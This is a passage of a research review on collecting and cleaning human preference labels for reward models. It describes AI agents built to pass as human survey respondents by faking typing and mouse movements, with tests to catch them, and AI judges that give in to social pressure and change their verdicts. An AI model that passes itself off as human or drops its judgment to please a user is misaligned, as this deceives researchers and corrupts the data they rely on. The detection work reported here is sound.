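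In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that completes surveys by itself. A language model received an invented age, income and education level, along with its earlier answers, and used these to answer each new question. Other software imitated human reading times and mouse movements, and typed one key at a time with occasional mistakes.

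The program failed ten of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. On a question with instructions for humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the program typed 17 every time. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that few people could do, such as writing code in the old programming language FORTRAN.

These trials show what such a program can do, but not how many people use one. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that this work and later articles overstate the threat and conflate distinct risks. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have a conflict of interest.

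Zhang and colleagues found that other tests catch such agents. They gave 12 tests to AI agents and, to measure false alarms, to 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests, none of them an ordinary attention check, flagged many agents and very few people. One checked for inhuman typing patterns, one used questions that models can answer but most people can't, and two hid instructions in transparent text. The fifth was reCAPTCHA, a commercial tool that checks for automated behaviour.

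The researchers flagged every respondent that failed at least one of these tests. This rule flagged 2.4% of the people and every commercial agent working alone, including agents with an extended version of Westwood's instructions. When a person helped one agent, ChatGPT Atlas, the rule flagged only 67% of its runs, though a flaw in the survey may have lowered that figure.

One expert who knew all the tests built an agent that tried to evade four of them and was never caught by those four. The agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. That cost protects cheap surveys better than it protects expert labelling, because 22.5 minutes of work would earn $150 at the $400 an hour that recruiters have advertised for lawyers.

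When cheating is rare, even tests with a low false-alarm rate can flag more innocent people than cheaters. If 1% of annotators use an agent and the tests catch all of them, a 2.4% false-alarm rate means that about 70% of the people flagged are innocent. A failed test therefore justifies checking an annotator's work more closely, but not dismissing the annotator.

Most of these tests also need adapting to a screen on which annotators mainly click:

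| Check | Evidence | Use on a preference screen |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed questions | Westwood's program passed 99.8% of attention checks | Chatbots pass |
| Gold pairs, repeated pairs | No direct test | Capable chatbots should pass both |
| Typing patterns | Flagged none of the 211 people and every agent working alone, except the one built to evade the tests | Need typed text, such as an occasional comment |
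| Hidden instructions | Fewer than 2% of people failed | May catch agents and annotators who copy the whole page |
| Records of copying | Xu and Malkin had no confirmed cases to measure errors against | Reveal text copied into a chatbot but miss screenshots |

A hidden instruction can spoil a genuine label, so it belongs on test items. Blind annotators can also be unfairly flagged, because their screen readers may read the instruction aloud.

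A developer can also run the pairs through popular chatbots and look for annotators who match one of them too often. If a careful annotator matches a chatbot on 73% of pairs and someone who copies it matches on 95%, about 25 pairs are enough to tell them apart at the 5% risks used earlier. Detecting someone who copies it only a fifth of the time takes more than 1,000 pairs. No published trial seems to have tested this check, and it would wrongly flag people whose own choices happen to resemble the chatbot's.

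Attempts to prevent AI use have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked people on Prolific not to use AI, the number of suspected users fell from four in 50 to none, a difference that could be due to chance. With copy and paste disabled on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants were still suspected of using AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Asking people not to use AI is still worthwhile because it takes one sentence and makes the rule clear.

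### Replacing annotators openly

A developer can avoid annotators' covert use of language models by giving the labeling to a model directly. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) made an early case for this in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, using 6,183 tweets and news articles. The tasks, such as deciding whether a tweet was about content moderation, had written definitions. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than Mechanical Turk workers on average. At its most consistent setting, it gave the same label in two runs 97% of the time, while two crowdworkers agreed 56% of the time and two trained research assistants 79%.

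High consistency did not guarantee accuracy, since ChatGPT was right only 59% of the time on one yes/no task. Accuracy meant matching the label that two research assistants had agreed on, so the comparison left out texts on which they disagreed, which are the ones most like a close preference pair.

How well a language-model judge agrees with people about preferences depends on which people the developer asks. In Narayanan's study, the same model agreed far better with the experts than with the crowd panel. Judges also have biases, such as GPT-4o's preference for the later answer in *Cheems*. Position bias is the easiest to correct, because the developer can present each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes. This doubles the cost and doesn't correct other biases. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which judges favoured wordy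 or flattering answers.

A judge may also favour answers from its own model family, a bias known as self-preference. The risk is greater when a developer uses one version of a model to train the next, because the new model is then rewarded for sounding like the old one. The developer can measure this bias by comparing how often the judge and careful human annotators choose that family's answers on the same pairs.

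Using a language model to label data is much cheaper than paying people. Gilardi and colleagues paid less than a third of a cent per label in 2023, about a thirtieth of the Mechanical Turk price. Even if comparing two long answers cost ten times as much as labeling a tweet, it would cost about three cents, while paying a person $15 an hour for the five minutes it takes to read them would cost $1.25.

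### Fifteen judges under pressure

Wu tested whether language models stand by their choices as judges. Fifteen models each judged 200 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF and explained their decisions. Wu then told each model it had chosen the other response, as in "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked what made that response stronger. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

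Social pressure had a much stronger effect. In this condition, the second message described the model's choice correctly but called the other answer much better and urged the model to reconsider. The median model switched to the other answer 91.4% of the time. This figure covers 13 of the 15 models because a coding error mixed the two conditions for the other two. Wu's human participants failed to report a similar share of swaps, 91%, but they were under no pressure.

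Some models seem to have noticed the false account by checking it against their own written reasons. When the first reply gave only a choice, without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models. In DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models almost never accepted the false account with or without reasons, so the surge described in the paper's abstract did not occur in all models.

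Wu also reports that models were more likely to accept a false account when their original preference was weak. But a preference counted as weak whenever it conflicted with the human label in HH-RLHF, so the false account in these cases matched the annotator's choice. Some models may have accepted it because that answer was better.

These results have little bearing on ordinary labelling, in which a judge receives one prompt and returns one label, and nobody argues with it afterwards. Neither the 1.5% nor the 91.4% is an error rate for such labels. The results matter more when several judges debate a pair, or when an annotator asks a chatbot for a verdict and then objects to it. In the second case, the chatbot will usually change its verdict to match the annotator's opinion.

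A single prompt can also contain pressure, for example if one of the answers includes an emphatic claim that it is correct. Wu did not test this, but a developer could do so by adding "I prefer the first answer" to a random half of prompts and counting how many verdicts change. The experiment included small models such as GPT-4o-mini, so current judges may behave differently.

### Dividing the pairs between models and people

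A common compromise is to let a judge label most pairs and send the contested ones to people. The best evidence for it comes from the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, in which this combination beat either people or the AI alone. The case is weaker for preferences, because a contested pair may have no better answer. Annotators are also most likely to satisfice on such pairs. One hurried label on each would add little, so the developer should pay for several careful ones or accept a tie.

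People should also label a random sample of the pairs on which the judge seems confident. A judge that favours long answers may be most confident when one answer is much longer, and those pairs would otherwise never reach a person. If people disagree with the judge on about 10% of 400 such pairs, the standard error of that rate is 1.5 percentage points.

Frankel and colleagues go further, using a random sample to correct the model's labels during training. To illustrate with percentages, suppose that a judge prefers the longer answer in 62% of 100,000 pairs. In a random sample of 1,000 of those pairs, the judge prefers it in 61% and people prefer it in 54%. The corrected estimate for people is 54% + (62% − 61%) = 55%.

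In training, the method corrects the direction in which each batch of labels would move the trained model. A full correction removes the judge's bias on average but makes training depend heavily on a few human labels, and adding more model labels can't remove their random variation. The method therefore corrects only a share a of the gap between human and model labels. With unlimited model labels, the best share is

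a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the judge's bias, n is the number of human labels, and S is the part of their variation that the judge's labels can't predict. A perfect judge has B = 0 and needs no correction. With B = 0.1, S = 1 and 100 human labels, the best share is one half, and with 10,000 human labels it is 99%. In practice nobody knows B or S, so the method adjusts the share as training goes on. Frankel and colleagues report better results than earlier methods when human labels were scarce, in experiments with models of up to about three billion parameters.

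Using a judge's verdicts as labels can also erase disagreement between people. If 60% of careful people prefer A, their labels give a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. A judge that always picks the majority's favourite labels A as better every time, and a reward model trained on those labels keeps widening the gap. Recording the judge's estimated probability instead would help, but only if the developer has checked those probabilities against how people's preferences divide.

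The most basic objection is that language model judges learned their preferences partly from human labels, and developers then validate them against more human labels. A judge can still be more accurate than an annotator. If annotators are right 84% of the time and their errors are independent, a judge that always finds the better answer agrees with them on 84% of pairs, while they agree with one another on only 73%. But a judge that shares the annotators' habits can also agree with them more often than they agree with one another. To tell these cases apart, developers need labels from people with ample time, or pairs in which one answer has an error that anyone can confirm.

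Replacing most annotators therefore makes the effort of the remaining ones more important. Suppose the annotators of the 1,000-pair sample had picked the longer answer without reading on 20% of the pairs. They would have chosen the longer answer 0.8 × 54% + 20% = 63% of the time, and the corrected estimate for all 100,000 pairs would have been 64% instead of 55%. The 64% estimate would be further from the truth than the judge's original 62%.

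## Combining, weighting and filtering labels

Some careless labels get past every check, so a developer needs a way to use labels of uneven quality. The simplest way is to collect several labels for each pair and take the majority. In the running example, each annotator picks the better answer 84% of the time. A majority of three independent annotators is then right 0.84³ + 3 × 0.84² × 0.16 = 93% of the time.

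### Three labels on one pair, or one label on each of three

The money spent on labeling one pair three times could instead buy single labels on three different pairs. The number of labels needed for a given precision grows roughly as 1/(2p − 1)², where p is the accuracy of a label, so (2p − 1)² roughly measures what one label adds to training. At 84% accuracy, a single label adds 0.68² = 0.46 and three add 1.39, while the majority label from three annotators adds only 0.74. By this measure, three single labels add more than one majority label at every level of accuracy, from a third more when annotators are nearly guessing to three times as much when they are nearly perfect. They also train the reward model on more prompts. The comparison assumes that new pairs are cheap, which is usually true when a language model writes the answers.

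Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, reach a similar result for classification. They show that labelling every item once is the best use of a fixed budget if annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time, just below the 84% in the running example. This threshold comes from an upper limit on the model's error, so repeated labelling is not necessarily better when annotators are less accurate. In one of their experiments with photographs, single labels did best with a training method that estimates each annotator's accuracy, even though only a fifth of the simulated annotators were reliable and the rest guessed. With a standard method, performance instead improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five.

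Heavy noise can reverse the advice to label new items rather than relabel old ones. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added errors to the labels of handwritten digits and found that relabelling old images became more valuable, relative to labelling new ones, as the error rate rose. The (2p − 1)² measure doesn't capture this because it measures only the information in the labels, not how well a particular training method extracts it.

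Developers can also pay for better labels. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compares careful labels at $1 each with weak ones at 10 cents. In its example, it was best to buy only weak labels on budgets up to $64, only careful ones above $1,024, and a mixture in between. The prices were arbitrary, so the thresholds don't carry over, but the pattern is useful. Weak labels add nothing once a developer can afford enough careful ones to train the model almost fully.

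Collecting one label per pair is still the usual practice. *ResponseRank* (2025) used only one of MultiPref's four labels for each pair, chosen at random, to imitate typical data collection.

### When repetition pays

Repeated labeling is most clearly justified for test sets. In the running example, a model that always picked the better answer would score 84% against single labels but 93% against majority labels. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images as well as text, used three expert annotators for each item and offered them $250 an hour. Repeated labeling also makes sense when pairs are scarce, for example when a developer has only 300 real questions from patients and every pair already has one label.

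Measuring annotators' accuracy also requires having several of them label the same items. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) proposes using majority votes on a small set of items to create an answer key, then testing every annotator against it. When annotators are right 84% of the time, the paper's formula requires 16 votes per item to guarantee an error below 5%, but direct calculation shows that a majority vote of five is already right 97% of the time. The key's reliability depends on annotators making errors independently.

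In Stiennon and colleagues' data, using the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, slightly below the 78% expected if labelers' errors were independent. The gap may be due to chance, but shared errors or pairs that were hard to judge could also cause it.

Voting can't remove an error that most annotators make. But annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, the same rate at which they agreed with the researchers, so they probably didn't share a strong habit that the researchers lacked. Differences in difficulty are a more likely explanation. If half of the pairs were toss-ups and everyone were right on 97% of the others, two people would still agree 72% of the time, but a majority of three would match a researcher only 73% of the time, because voting doesn't help on toss-ups. The actual rate was 77%, which is much closer to what equal difficulty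 would produce.

### Keeping the split instead of the winner

A developer who has several labels on a pair can also train on all of them separately. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) proves that this works better than majority voting when the model's assumptions fit the data. Majority voting converges more slowly but is more robust when those assumptions don't fit. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) shows that voting can lead to the right classifier where a misspecified model trained on separate labels would not. That advantage is most striking with three or more possible labels, so it may matter less for a choice between two answers.

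The main drawback of majority voting on preferences is that it exaggerates agreement. If 60% of careful people prefer A, separate labels give a score gap of 0.41. A majority of three picks A 65% of the time, which raises the gap to 0.61, and a majority of 25 picks A 85% of the time. *How many labelers do you have?* reports the same problem in experiments where models trained on majority votes gave probabilities that didn't match actual frequencies. Separate labels are therefore the better default for training, and majority votes suit test questions that have a right answer.

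Majority voting also strengthens a bias that annotators share. Suppose annotators pick the longer answer without comparing quality on 20% of pairs and judge the rest carefully. A better but shorter answer that 60% of careful judges prefer then gets 48% of the labels. It wins 47% of majority votes among three annotators and 34% among 101.

### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

A simple vote counts careful and careless annotators equally. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate the right answers and the annotators' error rates together, without an answer key. It gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often they choose each label when a given answer is right. Khetan and colleagues describe the procedure:

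1. Take the majority label on each item as the provisional answer.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with the provisional answers to estimate that person's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to accurate annotators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl label the same 100 pairs. All three agree on 45. Ana disagrees with the other two on 13 pairs, Ben on 21 and Carl on 21. For simplicity, we give each person a single accuracy instead of a full matrix. If we treat the majority label as correct, Ana is right on 87 pairs and Ben and Carl on 79 each.

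The algorithm next weighs the 13 pairs on which Ana disagrees with both Ben and Carl. The odds in favour of her answer are 0.87/0.13 = 6.7, and the odds in favour of the other answer are (0.79/0.21)² = 14.2. Ana therefore has a 6.7/(6.7 + 14.2) = 32% chance of being right on each pair. The algorithm uses this probability, rather than a firm verdict, when it estimates the accuracies again. After many rounds, the estimates settle at 90% for Ana and 70% for Ben and Carl. The odds are then 9 to 5.4, so the algorithm chooses Ana's answer on all 13 pairs. The original labels already contained evidence for trusting her more, since she agrees with each of the others on 66% of pairs and they agree with each other on only 58%.

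If those estimates are correct, the algorithm is right on 90% of the pairs and a simple majority vote on 87%. Gains in practice are often this small. Khetan and colleagues used the raw labels of MS-COCO, a photo collection with about nine annotators per image. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model trained on majority votes scored 0.433, one trained on Dawid and Skene's estimates scored 0.447, and one trained on the correct labels scored 0.512. *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) also found that this kind of estimation often left fewer errors than voting, but took much longer to compute.

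MACE (multi-annotator competence estimation) is an extension aimed at spammers. It assumes that each annotator gives the right answer with some probability, called competence, and otherwise draws an answer at random according to personal habit. This is the two-state model with a separate effort rate and habit for each annotator, except that annotators are always right when they answer carefully.

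If the labels are "left" and "right", both methods can detect someone who always clicks on one side. As with payments for agreement, catching someone who always picks the longer answer requires recording the choices as "longer" and "shorter".

### Where the estimates go wrong

Both methods assume that every pair has one right answer. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer blunt answers and 40% prefer tactful ones, and that the two groups disagree on 30% of pairs. With enough votes, the majority view becomes the provisional answer, and each member of the minority appears to be right only 70% of the time. Someone who shares the majority's taste but picks at random on 60% of pairs gets the same score, so accuracy alone can't distinguish careful work from guessing.

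*NUTMEG* (2025) tries to separate spam from real disagreement by assuming that each subgroup of annotators has its own right answer. In its simulations, annotators are spamming only when they ignore their own group's answer, so disagreement between groups doesn't count as an error. This helps if differences of taste match the groups in the model, but a preference for blunt answers, for example, may not correlate with age, nationality or anything else a developer would think to record.

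Too little overlap between annotators causes a different failure. If every pair has only one label, that label is always the majority, so the algorithm estimates that every annotator is perfectly accurate. An estimate of 84% accuracy has a standard error of about 12 percentage points with ten shared pairs, and about four with 100. Khetan and colleagues avoid the need for overlap by training a model on the raw labels, estimating each annotator's accuracy from agreement with the model's predictions, and then retraining the model with weights based on those estimates. Two rounds were enough in their experiments. The equivalent for preference data would compare annotators with a reward model. If that reward model has learned to favour length, this method will overestimate the accuracy of annotators who pick the longer answer.

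All of these methods fail when most annotators share the same shortcut. Suppose that three of five annotators always pick the longer answer, the other two judge carefully, and the longer answer is better in half of the pairs. The majority label is then always the longer answer, so the three careless annotators appear to be right every time and the careful two appear to be guessing. Further rounds reinforce the mistake. The final labels are right half the time, and the developer has an apparent reason to dismiss the two careful annotators.

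### Does removing bad labels help?

A developer can also use these estimates to drop the least reliable annotators. Stiennon and colleagues tried this in 2020, but it did not help. They also set a confidence threshold for each annotator, above which they expected labels to match the researchers' choices 80% of the time. Labels below the threshold were less useful, but including them still made the reward model more accurate.

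By a rough calculation, if all labels have equal weight, removing a weaker annotator should improve the estimate when their 2p − 1 is less than half that of the others. When the others are right 84% of the time, the break-even accuracy is 67%, which corresponds to an effort rate of 50%. OpenAI probably had few annotators that weak, because it had already dismissed the worst. Its least proficient annotators agreed with researchers on about 65% of the hardest pairs, and the researchers agreed with each other at about the same rate on such pairs. The 2020 result is therefore good evidence against filtering a well-managed team, but weak evidence about an unscreened crowd.

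Later studies have found gains from filtering. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data by training an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scoring its answers with a separate reward model. The best method scored both answers in every pair with six public reward models and removed the pair if more than half of them gave the rejected answer the higher score. The table shows average scores for this method and three others.

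| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove if most reward models object | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse the label if most object | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove only if all six object | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Remove if GPT-4o objects | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |

Removing pairs whose labels contradicted most models' predictions was the only one of the 13 methods that did better than no cleaning on all four datasets. Reversing those labels did worse than leaving them unchanged on three of the four. This makes sense if many of the suspicious labels were correct or belonged to pairs with no clear winner.

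The figures are probably noisy. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six models voted against roughly halved the score, but removing those pairs and others raised it well above the starting point. It is hard to see why the data would produce that pattern. The judge was also a reward model, so if it shared a bias with the six voters, filtering towards that bias would look like an improvement.

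Other recent results also favour selection:

- *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) added 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set and gained almost nothing. Curated pairs improved the reward model steadily, and 290,000 of them were enough for an eight-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.
- *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) had a small language model label HH-RLHF. Training a larger model on the 30% of labels in which the small one was most confident gave an average score of 70.0%. Using all of its labels gave 66.7%, and using the human labels gave 65.7%.
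- *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) compared pairs chosen by a reward model with equally many random pairs. Selection improved some datasets a lot and others much less.

These comparisons test different things. Comparing equal numbers of labels shows whether the selected labels are better than average, but the discarded ones could still have helped. OpenAI's researchers asked whether to discard labels they had already paid for. Most of the later studies also filtered pairs rather than people, and some of the labels came from language models, whose errors are more likely to be biased in one direction. A biased label can do harm even if its source is right more than 67% of the time.

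The evidence therefore supports removing labels when a test on separate, carefully made labels shows an improvement, but not routinely removing the bottom tenth of annotators.

### Removing minority views with careless work

Most filters score annotators or pairs by agreement, so they tend to remove unusual opinions too. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022) shows that annotators can agree closely without being correct. The researchers tested 200 Mechanical Turk workers who wanted to judge summaries. Excluding the 62 who failed an attention check raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.25 to 0.41. Twelve people passed the remaining tests, at a cost of about $43 each, and agreed with each other more than three experts did. But their judgments matched experts' judgments less well than the researchers had expected.

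*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) added artificial spammers to real datasets and tested whether filters could find them. MACE and two agreement-based filters did better than chance at finding spammers who answered at random. Spammers who always gave the same answer were harder to find. MACE identified them perfectly in DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, but did poorly in a second dataset. The agreement-based filters never beat chance on these spammers, and using them reduced the variety of the remaining ratings. Removing these spammers should have increased that variety, so the filters must have been removing people who genuinely disagreed.

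Filtering by pair carries the same risk. For *Aligning Human Sense*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) kept ratings of AI-generated videos when all four annotators agreed or one differed by a single point. They trained a model on these ratings and replaced the rest with its scores. Video generators trained with the revised ratings scored 1.4 to 2.1 points higher on a 100-point scale than those trained with the raw ratings. The method may well have removed careless ratings, but it also replaced every strong disagreement with a prediction based on cases where people agreed. That is reasonable for rating smooth motion, where most people want the same thing, but a poor way to rate humour, because tastes differ more.

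Filtering annotators by self-consistency keeps those who hold a steady minority view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues propose excluding annotators below a consistency threshold, responses that change with the wording, and items on which most people are inconsistent. Such filters can still change the outcome, and by the paper's count 18.6% of harm verdicts flipped. They also keep annotators who follow the same shortcut every time.

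It is safer to remove annotators for faults that don't depend on taste, such as choosing an answer with an obviously made-up claim or finishing faster than anyone could read. Before discarding any labels, a developer should check whether the remaining ones split differently on contested pairs. Removing random error should make these splits more decisive without favouring one kind of answer. If one kind of answer gains across the contested pairs, the filter has probably removed a taste or a habit, and only careful labels can show which.

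### Correcting the loss for random error

Training can allow for errors without identifying any particular wrong label. The simplest method, label smoothing, treats each label as only partly certain. Let e be the share of labels that are reversed, L the usual penalty for the recorded label, and L′ the penalty if the label were the other way round. The smoothed penalty is

(1 − e)L + eL′

With e = 0.1, the penalty on a single pair is lowest when the model gives the recorded choice a 90% probability. This stops the model from becoming too sure of any label, but it also shrinks scores that random error has already shrunk. Chowdhury and colleagues change the sign of the second term and rescale the result:

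[(1 − e)L − eL′] / (1 − 2e)

When e = 0.1, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.125 and the reversed one a weight of −0.125. If the correct label has penalty C and the wrong one W, the average over random reversals is

0.9 × (1.125C − 0.125W) + 0.1 × (1.125W − 0.125C) = C

On average, the model therefore trains as if every label were correct. The method works for both reward models and DPO, where it is called robust DPO. If e is the error rate, it needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as error-free training, because the correction removes the distortion but doesn't restore the lost precision. At a 40% error rate, the weights are 3 and −2, so accidental patterns in a small dataset can have a large effect.

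Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by training a small model to write positive film reviews after reversing 40% of the labels. The average reward, with 1 close to the maximum, was 0.99 with robust DPO, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with label smoothing. Smoothing did help when they trained a reward model first, with scores of 0.94 for the robust loss, 0.87 for smoothing and 0.78 for neither. The true error rate in HH-RLHF is unknown, so they tried four assumed error rates and got the best results with 10%. As judged by GPT-4, a seven-billion-parameter model then improved its win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for smoothing.

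The correction assumes that errors are random. In the running example, careless annotators get 10% of all labels wrong whether they label 20% of pairs by tossing a coin or by picking the longer answer. The table shows what each loss does in the two cases.

| Loss, with e = 0.1 | Coin tosses: score gap | Length habit: weight on quality | Length habit: weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.22 | 1.32 | 0.60 |
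| Label smoothing | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Robust | 1.66 | 2.12 | 1.20 |
| Ordinary, all labels careful | 1.66 | 1.66 | 0 |

The robust loss corrects exactly for annotators who choose at random. When annotators habitually choose the longer response, however, it doubles the weight on length and also increases that weight relative to the weight on quality. This happens because the formula scales the labels up as if noise had only shrunk the true preferences, which scales up the bias too.

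Setting e too high can also erase a real minority preference. An agreement rate of 73% could result from a 16% error rate or from careful annotators who split 84 to 16. If a developer enters e = 0.16 in the second case, the corrected preference becomes (0.84 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.32) = 100%, and the score gap grows without limit. The error rate should come from gold pairs or repeated pairs, not from disagreement between people.

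Errors that depend on the item are harder to correct. Pan and colleagues injected such errors into HelpSteer and compared 16 methods with ordinary training. Without a correction, the reward model explained 9% of the variation in the true labels. A standard correction with fixed error rates raised this to 12%, and the best earlier method to 28%. Their own method reached 31% by leaving out labels that conflicted with the labels of similar answers. They acknowledge that it may fail when errors follow a systematic pattern. For example, if every annotator prefers long answers, the resulting labels don't conflict, so the method wouldn't leave them out.

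### Modelling each annotator's habit

The two-state model suggests a correction for bias. For annotator i, let

P(A) = ηᵢσ(d) + (1 − ηᵢ)bᵢ

where σ(d), the Bradley-Terry probability for a score difference of d, replaces p, and each annotator has a separate effort rate ηᵢ and habit bᵢ. For someone who falls back on length, bᵢ is 1 when A is longer and 0 when it is shorter. In the running example, the better answer wins 87.2% of labels when it is longer and 67.2% when it is shorter. Solving 0.8σ(d) + 0.2 = 0.872 and 0.8σ(d) = 0.672 gives σ(d) = 0.84 both times. The full weight on quality returns and the weight on length disappears.

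The correction requires ηᵢ and bᵢ, which can't be estimated reliably from the labels alone because a habit of picking long answers and a real preference for them produce the same choices. Gold pairs balanced by length make it possible to estimate both values, at least for the group as a whole. No published trial appears to have trained a language model's reward model this way.

A simpler approach is to fit length as a separate term and leave it out when scoring answers. This also removes any real preference annotators have for detail, and *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that it can shift optimization pressure to other surface features. Length also matters when a developer evaluates the trained model. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that differences in length explained about a third of their largest model's advantage over one trained without human feedback. Adjusting for length lowered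 the rate at which people preferred its summaries to human-written ones by roughly five points, to about 65%.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a social chatbot. The developers compared length, formatting, emojis and stock phrases in chosen and rejected answers, then tracked the same features in the model's output after each stage of training. They updated the list of features as the model changed. This can catch a new bias early, but a difference between chosen and rejected answers doesn't show whether annotators were careless or actually preferred those features.

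A small set of careful labels can show how much of the weight on a feature such as length comes from hurried annotators' habits. The adaptive method of Frankel and colleagues, which corrects a language model's labels with a few human ones, could in principle correct hurried annotators' labels with those of people who had ample time. For length, a developer can fit the same reward formula to both sets and remove only the excess weight. If the fitted weight is 0.60 in the main dataset and 0.20 in the careful labels, the developer subtracts 0.40. With 1,000 careful pairs, the standard error of the 0.20 is about 0.09, which is small enough to show that part of the 0.60 is habit, but the true careful weight could still be between about 0.03 and 0.37. With 4,000 pairs, the range narrows to about 0.12 to 0.28.
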